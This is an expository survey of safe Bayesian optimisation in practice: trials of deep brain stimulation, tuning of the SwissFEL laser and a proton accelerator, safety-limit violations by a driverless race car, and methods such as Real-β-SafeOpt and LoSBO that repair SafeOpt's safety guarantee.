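Deep brain stimulation poses a similar problem with electrodes inside the brain. It treats tremor and other symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but the wrong setting can cause tingling, muscle contractions or trouble speaking. In *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, Cooper and Netoff (2022) tested SafeOpt on a simulated cost function designed to be biologically plausible, with measurement noise based on experimental data. SafeOpt found the optimum as quickly as ordinary Bayesian optimisation and was much better at avoiding settings where this function was high. With three settings to tune, it needed about 30 trials. More noise slowed it down, and it did worse when the stimulator could change its settings only in coarse steps.

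Such a simulation can show whether the search is short enough to try on a patient, but its safety result depends on the shape the researchers chose for the cost function. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) tested a similarly named algorithm in live rats. The algorithm learned a safety limit for each rat and found a high amplitude that did not harm the rat's performance on a memory task, without trying any amplitude above that limit.

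Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, used safe Bayesian optimisation on seven patients, five with Parkinson's disease and two with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured tremor on a scale from 0 to 4, and the patients rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The algorithm chose among four contact configurations and amplitudes of up to 5 volts, in steps of 0.2 volts. The safe seed was 1 volt in each configuration.

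The performance score was the change in tremor plus a penalty for side effects, and lower scores were better. If stimulation reduced tremor from 3 to 1, the score before any penalty was −2. A mild side effect added 1, and a moderate one added 4, which made the setting score worse than no stimulation. The safety constraint ruled out only severe side effects, so a trial with moderate ones did not count as a violation.

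Sarikhani and colleagues certified settings as safe from confidence bounds alone, without a Lipschitz constant. Because this version expands aggressively, they limited how far the amplitude could rise. With a single active contact, it could rise by up to 1 volt if the patient had reported no side effects and by up to 0.5 volts after a mild one. A moderate or severe side effect stopped any further increase for that configuration. The system also allowed a rapid shutdown.

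The search took 17.7 trials on average, compared with 15.1 in ten patients for whom a clinician had set the maximum amplitudes in advance. Learning the limits therefore seems to have added only two or three trials. An earlier grid search, in different patients, had needed 25.2. The resulting settings reduced tremor about as much as the patients' existing clinical settings, but both patient and examiner knew which setting was active in the final comparison. Three of the seven patients preferred the automated setting, one preferred the clinical setting, and three had no preference.

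Sarikhani and colleagues report that the approach effectively avoided settings that cause side effects. But the hand-written limits on amplitude may explain much of this result, since the researchers did not test the algorithm without them. Seven patients are also too few to establish a low risk. Even if none of them had experienced a severe effect, the true rate could still be as high as 35%.

### When the safety reading is a person's report

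A scale from 0 to 3 gives a Gaussian process little warning of danger, because a patient may report 0 at several increasing amplitudes and then 3 at the next. The scores stay flat and then jump, much as the quadrotor's performance score did before its crash. Sarikhani and colleagues partly addressed this by building into the model's starting prediction the expectation that side effects increase with amplitude.

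They also note that some patients find it hard to rate a side effect numerically. A person who has lost sensation below a spinal injury may not feel the current doing harm there. In the tremor study, each setting ran for ten seconds before the movement tests began, and each test lasted another ten, so the reports could not cover effects that take hours to appear. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a spinal stimulation experiment that asked both the patient and the therapists for safety scores. A therapist may notice a problem that the patient does not feel, but may not know when the patient is in pain.

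The benefit can be just as hard to measure. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated treatments whose effects were small compared with the noise in a patient's responses. When the effect was less than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, standard Bayesian optimisation did not reliably find the best settings, because it took too many samples at the edges of the permitted range. Their example from a real study is an effect on reaction time of 0.185 standard deviations. At that size, separating a good setting from an ineffective one by two standard errors takes about 234 trials of each. They reduced the problem with a model that avoids the edges, but gave the optimiser the safety limit in advance. An algorithm that must discover the limit has to sample near it, so it can't simply use the same model.

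Responses also change over time. Sarikhani and colleagues saw tremor vary considerably in two patients regardless of the stimulation, and note that it can increase when a person is nervous or talking. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* likens some patient-guided searches to "trying on glasses", since patients compare each setting with the previous one. It also warns that patients' needs and condition change over time. StageOpt, like the original SafeOpt, never lowers a lower confidence bound, so a pattern it certifies as safe in the first week stays certified in the tenth, even if the patient has become more sensitive to it.

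Clinicians can supply a better seed than engineers usually have for a new machine, because they know which settings patients tend to tolerate. The 2024 spinal experiment started from 132 trials with settings typical of therapy, and its researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience. Starting this way reduces the risk but keeps the search close to current practice. The search may miss an unusual pattern that works much better, because reaching it would require testing painful ones first.

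## Tuning a free-electron laser with many settings

SafeOpt tuned two settings at a time on the quadrotor, and GoSafeOpt tuned at most four on the robot arm, but operators of a free-electron laser adjust dozens. Kirschner, Mutný, Krause and colleagues (2019) developed a safe search for such machines in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. They tested it on SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland.

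### Forty settings and one signal

A free-electron laser produces X-rays from fast electrons. At SwissFEL, a photocathode releases short pulses of electrons, and a series of accelerator modules raises their energy to 6 GeV. Along the way, magnets compress each pulse until it lasts a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The electrons then emit X-rays as they pass through undulators, which are rows of permanent magnets that force them onto a wavy path.

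The operators mainly aim to maximise the energy of the X-ray pulses, which a gas detector measures shot by shot. They have to retune the machine when a research group needs a different kind of pulse or when the machine drifts. In *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues tuned 40 settings: 24 target positions for the beam in the undulator section, the strengths of five focusing magnets in front of it, and 11 gaps between the undulators' rows of magnets. Each trial averaged ten shots, and the system could make one or two trials per second.

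Poor settings make the machine lose electrons from the beam. The resulting radiation can damage delicate equipment and slowly demagnetise the undulators, as Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*. Monitors along the machine measure these losses. If $f(x)$ is the pulse energy and $g_i(x)$ is the amount by which monitor $i$ exceeds its limit, the task is

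$$\max_x f(x)\quad\text{with}\quad g_i(x_t)\le0\ \text{ for every monitor } i \text{ and every trial } t.$$

Safe values are negative here, so the algorithm judges safety by the upper confidence bound.

### Why a grid fails

SafeOpt calculates confidence bounds for every combination of settings in a finite list. With ten values for each of 20 settings, the list has $10^{20}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to choose one trial. With 40 settings, the list has $10^{40}$. The SwissFEL conference paper describes even five settings as problematic.

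Ten values per setting would also be too coarse for safe expansion, because neighbouring values would differ by 11% of the range. With the kernel and confidence bounds that the researchers later used on accelerators, SafeOpt could use a nearly noise-free reading halfway between zero loss and the limit to certify settings only up to about 6% of the range away, so it could not leave a seed with such a reading. If 16 settings change together by equal amounts, each can move only about 1.5%, because the kernel depends on the total distance.

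Even without the grid, a second difficulty remains, which also arises in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Before every trial, the algorithm must search a 40-dimensional space for the setting with the highest score under its selection rule, and that score has many local peaks. On SwissFEL this search should take well under a second, or it slows the tuning down.

### One line at a time

The 2019 algorithm, LineBO, replaces the large search with a sequence of searches along straight lines. It starts from the best setting found so far, $\hat x$, and chooses a direction $l$. It then runs Bayesian optimisation only on the line

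$$\mathcal L=\{\hat x+a\,l:\ a\in\mathbb R\},$$

cut off where a setting would leave its permitted range. Suppose two magnets are both at 0.5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Moving 0.1 along the line sets them to 0.56 and 0.58. When the algorithm has found the best point on the line to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$, it draws a new line through that point and repeats the process.

The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. A line needs only a few hundred grid points, however many settings the machine has. The safe set on a line is an interval, so only its two ends can be expanders, the points where a good result could enlarge the safe set. SafeLineBO fits one Gaussian process over all the machine's settings to the results of every trial, so results from earlier lines also help to certify points on a new line as safe.

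The direction can be random, or it can change one setting at a time. On SwissFEL, Kirschner and colleagues instead estimated the direction in which the signal improves fastest. To do this, the algorithm first makes small changes around the best settings found so far, at least about as many changes as there are settings to tune. Operators can also watch a plot of the model's predictions along the current line and see where the model fits the data badly, which would be impossible in 40 dimensions.

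### What the guarantee keeps and loses

SafeLineBO keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee for every trial on every line, under the same assumptions, but loses the guarantee of finding the reachable optimum. For example, the safe combinations of two settings might form a U, with the seed at the top of the left arm and the best combination at the top of the right. SafeOpt can move down one arm and up the other. Every line in SafeLineBO must pass through the best combination found so far, and a straight line between the two tops crosses the unsafe gap. If performance is worse at the bottom of the U, the algorithm never moves its starting point there and stays on the left. This cannot happen if the safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe combinations stays within the set. Kirschner and colleagues expect the limitation to be mild in practice, particularly when the optimum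 is far from any violation.

Their convergence theorems leave out the safety constraint and assume random directions. After $K$ lines, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall from the best value is at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K}\Big)^{2/(d_e-1)}+\varepsilon .$$

The effective dimension $d_e$ is the number of independent directions in which the signal changes. It can be much smaller than the number of settings, because some settings on a laser duplicate the effect of others. The algorithm does not need $d_e$ as an input, but the search is slow when $d_e$ is large. Halving the first term takes four times as many lines if $d_e$ is 5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 21.

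Near a peak the result is much better. If the curvature there lies between $m$ and $M$ in every direction and the search stays in that region, the expected shortfall with $d$ settings is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon Md}{m}+\Big(1-\frac{m}{Md}\Big)^K\big(f^*-f(\hat x_0)\big),$$

where $f^*$ is the height of the peak and $\hat x_0$ the starting point. With 40 settings and curvatures that differ by a factor of ten, each line removes at least 1/400 of the remaining gap on average, apart from the error $\varepsilon$. Halving the gap could then take about 277 lines. The laser needed far fewer, but its runs used estimated directions of improvement, which the theorems do not cover.

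### Fifteen minutes on SwissFEL

For the first comparison, the researchers detuned the laser and then optimised the 24 beam positions. They ran LineBO (without a safety constraint) and Nelder–Mead twice each, all from the same starting point. Nelder–Mead is a standard method in accelerator work that moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values. LineBO improved faster and reached a higher pulse energy. The two methods ended at quite different beam positions, either because the laser has several local optima or because some settings barely affect the pulse energy.

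A second comparison tested the safety constraint. SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above a set minimum, while LineBO tried settings below it. SafeLineBO also improved faster, because the minimum kept it out of regions with a very weak signal. After 600 trials, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy exceeded that of the previous expert setting, which operators had found with the help of a random local search.

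In a single run with all 40 settings, the search reached good values after 800 trials, again in about 15 minutes. Each new direction required at least about 40 small changes, so the search must have completed fewer than 20 lines by then.

These runs did not test a limit on beam losses, because the loss monitoring system was unavailable. A minimum pulse energy is a useful requirement when other researchers are using the beam, but it is easier to meet than a loss limit. Pulse energy is also the quantity being maximised, so every improvement moves the laser further from the limit. The published comparison of runs with and without the constraint used 24 settings, so the 40-setting run is mainly evidence of speed.

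### A proton accelerator with 224 limits

The 2022 study applied the method to the institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator, which produces a beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. An interlock shuts the beam off if any of 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and current and temperature sensors, passes its limit. Restarting takes time, and operators consider it unacceptable to reach a limit. The goal was to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings by adjusting focusing magnets near the start of the machine.

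Kirschner and colleagues limited each trial to within 10% of the input range from the current best setting, because the feedback systems that stabilise the beam need time to follow large jumps. The new version alternates between two trials per magnet in a small ball around the best setting and ten trials along a line. If the most promising setting lies outside the safe set, the algorithm considers the nearest safe setting as a possible expander, so the safe set grows towards promising settings instead of in all directions.

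The comparison included a version of the line search without safety constraints and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws random trials around a promising region and adapts their spread. The researchers used a signal's warning level as its limit if it had one, so a violation did not always trigger an interlock.

| Method | Five magnets, low beam current | 16 magnets, full beam current |
|---|---|---|
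| Nelder–Mead | Violations at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 | Not reported |
| Line search without safety constraints | Interlock at step 19 | Not reported |
| CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no interlock | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| Safe line search, one magnet at a time, limited steps | No violation reported | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
| Safe line search, estimated directions, limited steps | No violation reported | Two complete runs without an interlock |

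At low current, CMA-ES and the safe methods all reduced the losses to a similar level, and the safe line search with estimated directions and limited steps was the fastest. Without the step limit, the search took about 1.5 times as long because of the time the machine needed to settle. The researchers report that their preferred method matched or improved on the loss level human operators achieved. At full current, they started from the normal operating settings, which were already close to the optimum, so there was less room for improvement.

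The interlock trip during a safe run shows how much depends on the details of the model. The full-current experiments used an earlier configuration, which combined all 224 signals into one constraint by taking their maximum. Even if each signal is smooth, the maximum can have a sharp corner where one signal overtakes another, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel predicts such corners badly. The configuration also had no safety margin, although the model predicts average losses and a single noisy reading can trigger the interlock. Finally, the researchers set $\beta$ to 1, so even if the model is correct, a setting whose upper bound lies exactly at the limit has a 16% chance of exceeding it.

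In the low-current experiment, they modelled the signals separately and kept 10% below each limit. This slowed the calculations to about 1.5 seconds per step. They did not repeat the full-current experiment with these precautions, so the full-current evidence is three runs of safe optimisation, one of which ended in an interlock.

The same study returned to SwissFEL and combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint. It tuned 10 beam positions according to the text, but 24 according to a figure caption. CMA-ES and the line searches with and without a step limit reached similar pulse energies, but the signal often dropped during the search without the limit. Limiting these drops matters when operators tune the laser during someone else's experiment. The researchers observed no losses, so this run did not show whether the algorithm would have stopped at the loss limit.

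At another laser facility, the European XFEL, Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers in the system that synchronises the machine. The search had to be short because machine time is expensive.

### Choosing the most informative safe trial

A line search avoids a large grid by restricting where the next trial can be. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by changing the rule for choosing that trial. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates how much a safe trial is likely to reveal about the safety of other settings, whereas SafeOpt tries the most uncertain candidate. ISE-BO needs no Lipschitz constant and can search a continuous range. LoS-GP-UCB, a method from Fiedler and colleagues, also works without a grid.

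For any setting $z$, the Gaussian process gives a probability $p$ that $z$ is unsafe. If safe values are again those above zero, $p=\Phi(-\mu_n(z)/\sigma_n(z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe is its entropy,

$$H_n(z)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when $p$ is one half, and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. The value of a trial at $x$ is the expected reduction in this entropy, averaged over the possible results $y$:

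$$I_n(x,z)=H_n(z)-\mathbb E_y\big[H_{n+1}(z)\mid x,y\big].$$

The exploration rule chooses the safe setting $x$ that reveals most about any one setting $z$:

$$x_{n+1}=\arg\max_{x\in S_n}\ \max_z\ I_n(x,z).$$

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* introduced this criterion. The exact average has no convenient formula, so the paper replaces the entropy with the close approximation $\ln2\cdot\exp\!\big(-\mu_n^2(z)/(\pi\ln2\,\sigma_n^2(z))\big)$.

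In the earlier Gaussian process example, a trial at setting 0 certified settings up to 0.46 and left setting 1.0 with a 23% chance of being unsafe, an entropy of 0.53. A trial at 0.46 would reduce the entropy to about 0.25 on average, a gain of 0.29. Repeating the trial at 0 would gain less than 0.001. If the noise variance at 0.46 were 1 instead of 0.01, the gain there would fall to about 0.04. SafeOpt would give the trial at 0.46 the same priority in both cases, because its selection rule does not account for how noisy the next measurement will be.

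To find the best setting as well, ISE-BO calculates how much each trial would reveal about the highest value in the safe set. It compares the two information gains and makes the trial with the larger one. Both gains have the same unit, but the comparison works best when performance and safety have similar scales.

The safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's and also requires a bound on the RKHS norm. For a finite list of settings, the 2026 paper shows that the algorithm eventually certifies every setting reachable from the seed and finds the best value among them to any chosen accuracy. Reachability depends on what the Gaussian process can certify instead of on a Lipschitz constant. The convergence proof does not extend to continuous ranges, which are the main reason for using the method.

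In their 2024 preprint, Bottero and colleagues compared ISE-BO with SafeOpt on 50 random problems with two settings, using 100 trials for each. Both methods found similarly good settings, and about 0.1% of each method's trials were unsafe, compared with about 38% for an unconstrained search. (The paper labels these figures, 0.001 and 0.379, as percentages, but they appear to be fractions, since 0.001% of 5,000 trials is less than one.) The two methods also performed similarly on a simulated Furuta pendulum.

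ISE-BO did better on a problem where the optimum could be reached only through settings barely above the safety threshold. SafeOpt was slow on this problem if its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. ISE-BO also did better in simulations with four and six settings, where measurements were noisier in one half of the range than in the other. It concentrated its trials where they were more informative and enlarged the safe set faster.

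With many settings, however, the new rule requires a large search before every trial. The computer has to choose $x$ and $z$ together, so 40 settings would mean searching in 80 dimensions. Bottero and colleagues therefore restricted each search to a random line, as in LineBO, for the problems with four and six settings.

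## Safety violations in tuning a race car, and why the guarantee can fail

Even a search over a single setting can break a safety limit if the Gaussian process starts from a wrong expectation. This happened with DevBot 2.0, a full-size driverless race car, at the Monteblanco circuit in Spain. *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, reprints the 2019 paper on the experiment, which Wischnewski wrote with Johannes Betz and Boris Lohmann.

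### One setting and three limits

The car's planning software sets the speed for each part of a fixed racing line from an estimate of the accelerations the tyres can deliver. The researchers tuned one number, a scale factor $\theta$ that multiplies these accelerations. At $\theta = 0.8$, the planner uses 80% of the estimated grip. A higher factor means a faster lap, so the algorithm searched for the highest $\theta$ that met the safety constraints. It did not use the lap time itself, because other cars on the track would distort it.

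Each trial was one lap, and the algorithm recorded the worst value of each of three quantities during the lap. The car's distance from its planned line had to stay below 0.7 metres. The slip of every wheel, which rises when a wheel spins or locks, had to stay below 10%. The difference between the angles at which the front and rear tyres slide sideways had to stay below 0.06 radians. This difference grows when the front tyres approach their limit and the car starts to run wide. Wheel slip and the angle difference are warning signs, like the quadrotor's peak rotation speed, because no sensor directly measures how close a car is to spinning.

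Wind or dirt on the track can make one lap worse than another at the same factor. A Gaussian process that has seen many laps becomes certain about the average lap, but this doesn't make the next lap average. The researchers therefore tightened each limit. If $\bar b$ is the true limit, $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation from lap to lap and $p$ a safety factor from the normal distribution, the algorithm works with

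$$b=\bar b-p\,\sigma_R .$$

Suppose wheel slip varies by one percentage point and the engineers accept a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. Then $p$ is about 2.33, and a true limit of 12.33% becomes a working limit of 10%. The correction is slightly too cautious early on because it adds the model's uncertainty to the variation between laps, even though independent errors partly cancel.

### Fourteen laps at Monteblanco

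The run lasted 14 laps and settled on a factor of 0.83, compared with the 0.9 the team had reached by manual tuning. Some laps broke the wheel slip limit, and these violations happened on the real car, not in simulation.

The violations had no visible consequences. Neither the safety driver nor the recorded data indicated any instability, and the researchers concluded that 10% was probably too low a limit for this car. The violations still matter because the algorithm had treated those laps as safe. If the limit had marked the point where the car spins, the same mistake would have caused an accident. As Wischnewski points out, the algorithm could change the factor only after a full lap, whereas a human driver who barely got through the first corner would slow down at once.

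The paper attributes the violations to a mismatch between the car's behaviour and the prior function, the prediction from which the Gaussian process starts. For each of the three quantities, with limit $b$, this function was

$$m(\theta)=b\,e^{5.5(\theta-1)} .$$

The assumed wheel slip reaches the 10% limit at a factor of 1.0 and three times the limit at 1.2. The researchers chose this assumption because manual driving had suggested that factors below 1.0 were not critical. The assumed slip at 0.83 is only 3.9%, but on the real car the algorithm could not go beyond 0.83 without risking a slip above 10%.

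The model also started out too confident. Before any data, its standard deviation for wheel slip was one percentage point. With confidence bounds of three standard deviations, the published settings would certify every factor up to about 0.90 as safe on all three limits before the first lap. In effect, the prior function served as a large, untested safe seed.

The kernel made this harder to correct. Its length scale, the distance over which results are assumed to be related, was only 0.04. A short length scale is normally cautious, because a good result certifies only nearby settings. Here it also meant that a bad result had little effect on predictions for settings further away. The correlation between results at factors of 0.80 and 0.90 was about 7%, so even a lap with high wheel slip at 0.80 would barely have changed the optimistic prediction at 0.90.

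In simulation, the algorithm adapted to a different error, brakes that were miscalibrated by 30%. The researchers ran ten searches of 50 laps with these brakes and ten with a normal car. The median factor was 0.94 for the normal car and 0.90 with the miscalibrated brakes, so the algorithm slowed the car although it was not given the brake error. It could do this because the error affected the car's distance from the planned line, which was one of the safety constraints.

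### Constants in place of a calculated beta

Safe exploration is still uncommon on hardware. Stenger and colleagues found it in 16 of the 110 hardware studies in their 2026 review, including the race car, the first quadrotor experiment and the walking robot. More than half of the studies, 57, used ordinary Bayesian optimisation without extensions.

Most practical work on safe exploration sets $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. The experiments described so far used values from 1 on the proton accelerator to 16 on the walking robot. Many researchers also fix the kernel's parameters before the run, because safety depends heavily on them. Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to choose these parameters when the function is truly unknown. They attribute the race car's violations to wrongly set kernel parameters, although the original paper attributes them to the prior function.

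SafeOpt's safety proof does not hold with such a constant, because the constant does not ensure that the true function stays within the confidence bounds. Fiedler and colleagues accept that constants have often worked well in practice, but they object that the strict safety requirement applies from the first trial, which rules out a tuning phase. An engineer who finds a good constant by trial and error may break the limit several times before the "safe" run begins. Copying a constant from an earlier project may be a reasonable precaution, but it does not guarantee safety.

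### A valid beta for the one-observation example

Fiedler and colleagues propose calculating a valid $\beta$ before each trial. They call SafeOpt with this change Real-β-SafeOpt. If the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance $\lambda$ of less than 1, the formula is

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big)-2\ln\delta}\, .$$

As before, $B$ is the bound on the RKHS norm, $K_t$ is the table of kernel values between the tried settings, and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. Extreme noise values must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The formula depends on the settings actually tried, so it does not need the maximum information gain, which is hard to calculate. Fiedler and colleagues trace the result to a 2012 doctoral thesis and note that few machine learning researchers have used it.

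In the earlier example, with one result of 1 at setting 0 and a safety threshold of 0, a $\beta$ of 2 certified settings up to a distance of about 0.46. Now let the norm bound be 2, $R$ be 0.1, the noise variance 0.01 and $\delta$ 0.01. The table of kernel values contains only the number 1, so

$$\beta_1=2+\frac{0.1}{0.1}\sqrt{\ln 101-2\ln 0.01}=2+\sqrt{4.62+9.21}\approx5.7 .$$

With this value, the safe distance shrinks to 0.14. The norm bound contributes 2 to the total and the noise contributes 3.7. Three more trials at setting 0 with the same result would extend the safe distance only to about 0.16, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the function's shape away from that setting.

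A larger norm bound can stall the search. With $B=10$, $\beta$ would be 13.7, and the lower bound would be −0.38 even at setting 0, where the measured value was 1. The algorithm would have to repeat its first trial several times before it could certify any new setting.

A user cannot avoid this problem by changing the assumptions to get a smaller $\beta$. If the Gaussian process assumed a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the formula would give a $\beta$ of only 2.3, but the measurement would have much less weight in the model. The prediction at setting 0 would fall to 0.5 and its standard deviation would rise to 0.71, so the lower bound would be about −1.1. A $\beta$ of 2 or 3 is therefore little evidence about safety unless the noise variance and the kernel are also known.

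### How often the limits failed in simulation

To measure the effect of a constant $\beta$, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with an RKHS norm of 10. They created 10,000 data sets for each function and fitted a Gaussian process to each data set. With $\beta=2$, the true function went outside the confidence bounds at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the bounds were reliable for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

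A function outside the bounds causes a safety violation only if the algorithm tries a setting at which the error makes an unsafe value look safe. The researchers therefore also ran the full search 10,000 times on each function, from two safe starting points. They set Real-β-SafeOpt's permitted failure probability to 1% and tested it with the correct norm bound and with two wrong ones. The table also includes their alternative, LoSBO, which does not use the norm for safety.

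| Algorithm | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
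| LoSBO, constant $\beta=2$ | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The violation rate averages about 4% over the 100 functions, but a user has one particular machine, whose rate could be much higher. For the worst function, more than a quarter of the runs broke the limit, and the user cannot know in advance whether the machine resembles that function or one of the harmless ones.

With the correct norm bound, the valid $\beta$ was safe in all one million runs, although the theory permitted failures in 1% of them, but in almost a third of the runs the search could not start. Doubling the norm bound raised this share to more than two thirds. When the bound was too low by a factor of four, the average violation rate stayed below 1%, but the worst function failed in 13% of runs. The guarantee did not hold in this case, because its 1% limit applies to each function separately.

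These tests favour the algorithms in one respect, because the Gaussian process used the same kernel that generated the functions. In another test, the researchers made the assumed length scale four times too long, and Real-β-SafeOpt broke the safety limit again. A norm bound that is correct for one length scale can be too low for a longer one, because a kernel with a longer length scale assumes smoother functions, and the same function can have a larger norm under it.

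### Why engineers cannot supply the norm bound

According to Fiedler and colleagues, nobody can currently derive a numerical bound on the RKHS norm from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. Engineers often know how much a temperature can rise per notch of a dial, or the greatest force a motor can exert, but the norm does not correspond to any such quantity. It depends on fine details of the function's shape that may have no practical importance.

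For the example's kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2)$, a ripple with the shape of the kernel's twentieth derivative and a maximum height of 0.01 has a norm of about 8.6. Adding it to a function with a norm of 1 gives a norm of at least 7.6, which violates the assumed bound of 2. Yet the machine would behave almost exactly as before, and no ordinary series of trials would reveal the ripple, because its height is only a tenth of the noise level.

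Choosing a very high bound to be safe does not solve the problem. The results for a bound of 20 show how quickly this stops the search, and users cannot tell what counts as high without a rough idea of the true value. The researchers who tuned the race car acknowledged in their 2019 paper that the norm is usually unknown in practice, and they followed the common advice to choose cautious parameters instead. Their short length scale was cautious, but their optimistic prior function undid much of its benefit.

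### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and judge. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, uses two. The function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and no measurement is off by more than $E$. After a measurement $y_{t-1}$ at setting $x_{t-1}$, the safe set becomes

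$$S_t=S_{t-1}\cup\{x\in D:\ y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ge h\},$$

where $D$, $d$ and $h$ have the same meaning as in SafeOpt. The true value at the tried setting is at least $y_{t-1}-E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit from there. Every setting in the new set is therefore safe. If the two assumptions hold, this is certain, with no failure probability.

The rest of SafeOpt stays the same. The Gaussian process is still used to identify which safe settings might be best or might enlarge the safe set, but no longer to determine which settings are safe. A wrong kernel, prior function or $\beta$ can therefore only slow the search. Users can even change $\beta$ during a run to get better results, which would be dangerous in SafeOpt.

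The one-observation example shows why LoSBO can also move faster. With this kernel, a function whose norm is at most 2 cannot change by more than 2 per unit, so $L=2$. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is unbounded, but the chance that any of 50 readings is more than 0.35 too high is only about 1%. With $E=0.35$, LoSBO certifies settings up to a distance of $(1-0.35)/2$, or about 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the valid $\beta$ alone and 0.21 for Real-β-SafeOpt, which also uses the Lipschitz constant. LoSBO reaches further while assuming less about the function because it needs a bound on the error of one measurement, whereas a valid $\beta$ must cover every setting and every later round.

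In the simulations, LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance, and almost every run could start. The researchers gave it a slightly high Lipschitz constant and a noise limit twice the true one, so its assumptions held with a margin. It also outperformed Real-β-SafeOpt when the assumed length scale was four times too long or five times too short. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the reachable optimum, because that proof needs the Gaussian process and the safe set to work together. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some unusual functions badly, although they did not encounter one in their tests.

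A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than a norm, but it can still be hard to find. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating the constant from trials on the machine itself is circular, because those trials must already be safe. The trials must also cover the steepest part of the function, which is often close to the unsafe region.

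Suppose a lap in the race car at a factor of 0.70 gave a wheel slip of 5%, with a noise limit of one percentage point. The team's prior function has a slope of 55 percentage points per unit at a factor of 1.0. LoSBO would allow a factor of up to 0.77 on the next lap if the engineers used that slope as the Lipschitz constant. The slope at 1.2 is three times as steep, and using it would lower the limit to 0.72. But the engineers would have based either number on the same driving experience that produced the faulty prior function. LoSBO would have prevented the violations only if their estimate of the slope had been cautious enough. LoSBO would at least have given them one number to question, and a single lap in which slip rose faster than expected would have shown that the number was wrong.

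Stenger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Johanna Menn, one of LoSBO's inventors, and others, which used the method's Lipschitz approach to tune a road car's steering controller.

### Removing the grid

LoSBO inherits SafeOpt's need for a grid of settings. LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using the simple shape of LoSBO's safe set. Each measurement certifies a ball around the tried setting, with radius

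$$r_j=\frac{y_j-E-h}{L}.$$

After 100 trials from a single safe seed, the safe set consists of at most 101 balls. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, starting from several points and moving uphill. It then tries the best setting found across all the balls. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and standard optimisation software can handle them. An imperfect search may miss the most promising setting, but every point it considers lies within a certified ball.

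Like Safe-UCB, LoS-GP-UCB does not use SafeOpt's potential expanders, so it could get stuck in the same way. In one-dimensional tests, it was only slightly worse than LoSBO and still better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues think that $\beta=2$ made the algorithm optimistic enough to explore. The choice of $\beta$ does not affect safety here.

The evidence is weaker for problems with more settings. The researchers used standard test functions with two, six and ten settings, but compared LoS-GP-UCB only with random search. They also found the Lipschitz constants by evaluating the functions on a fine grid, which nobody can do on a real machine. A single Lipschitz constant for ten settings must account for the steepest direction, so one sensitive setting shortens the permitted steps in the other nine unless the user rescales the settings.

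### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* takes another approach, keeping SafeOpt's reliance on the norm but trying to learn it. Stenger and colleagues list an estimated norm bound as an alternative to a known one.

Measurements can reveal that a norm bound is too low. If the values $y$ are free of noise and $K$ is the table of kernel values between the tried settings, no function with a norm below

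$$\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}$$

can pass through all of them. In the one-observation example, this minimum is 1. If a second trial at a distance of 0.14 gave a value of 0.7, the minimum would rise to 2.3 and rule out the assumed bound of 2. If it gave 0.9, the minimum would be 1.2, and the bound would survive.

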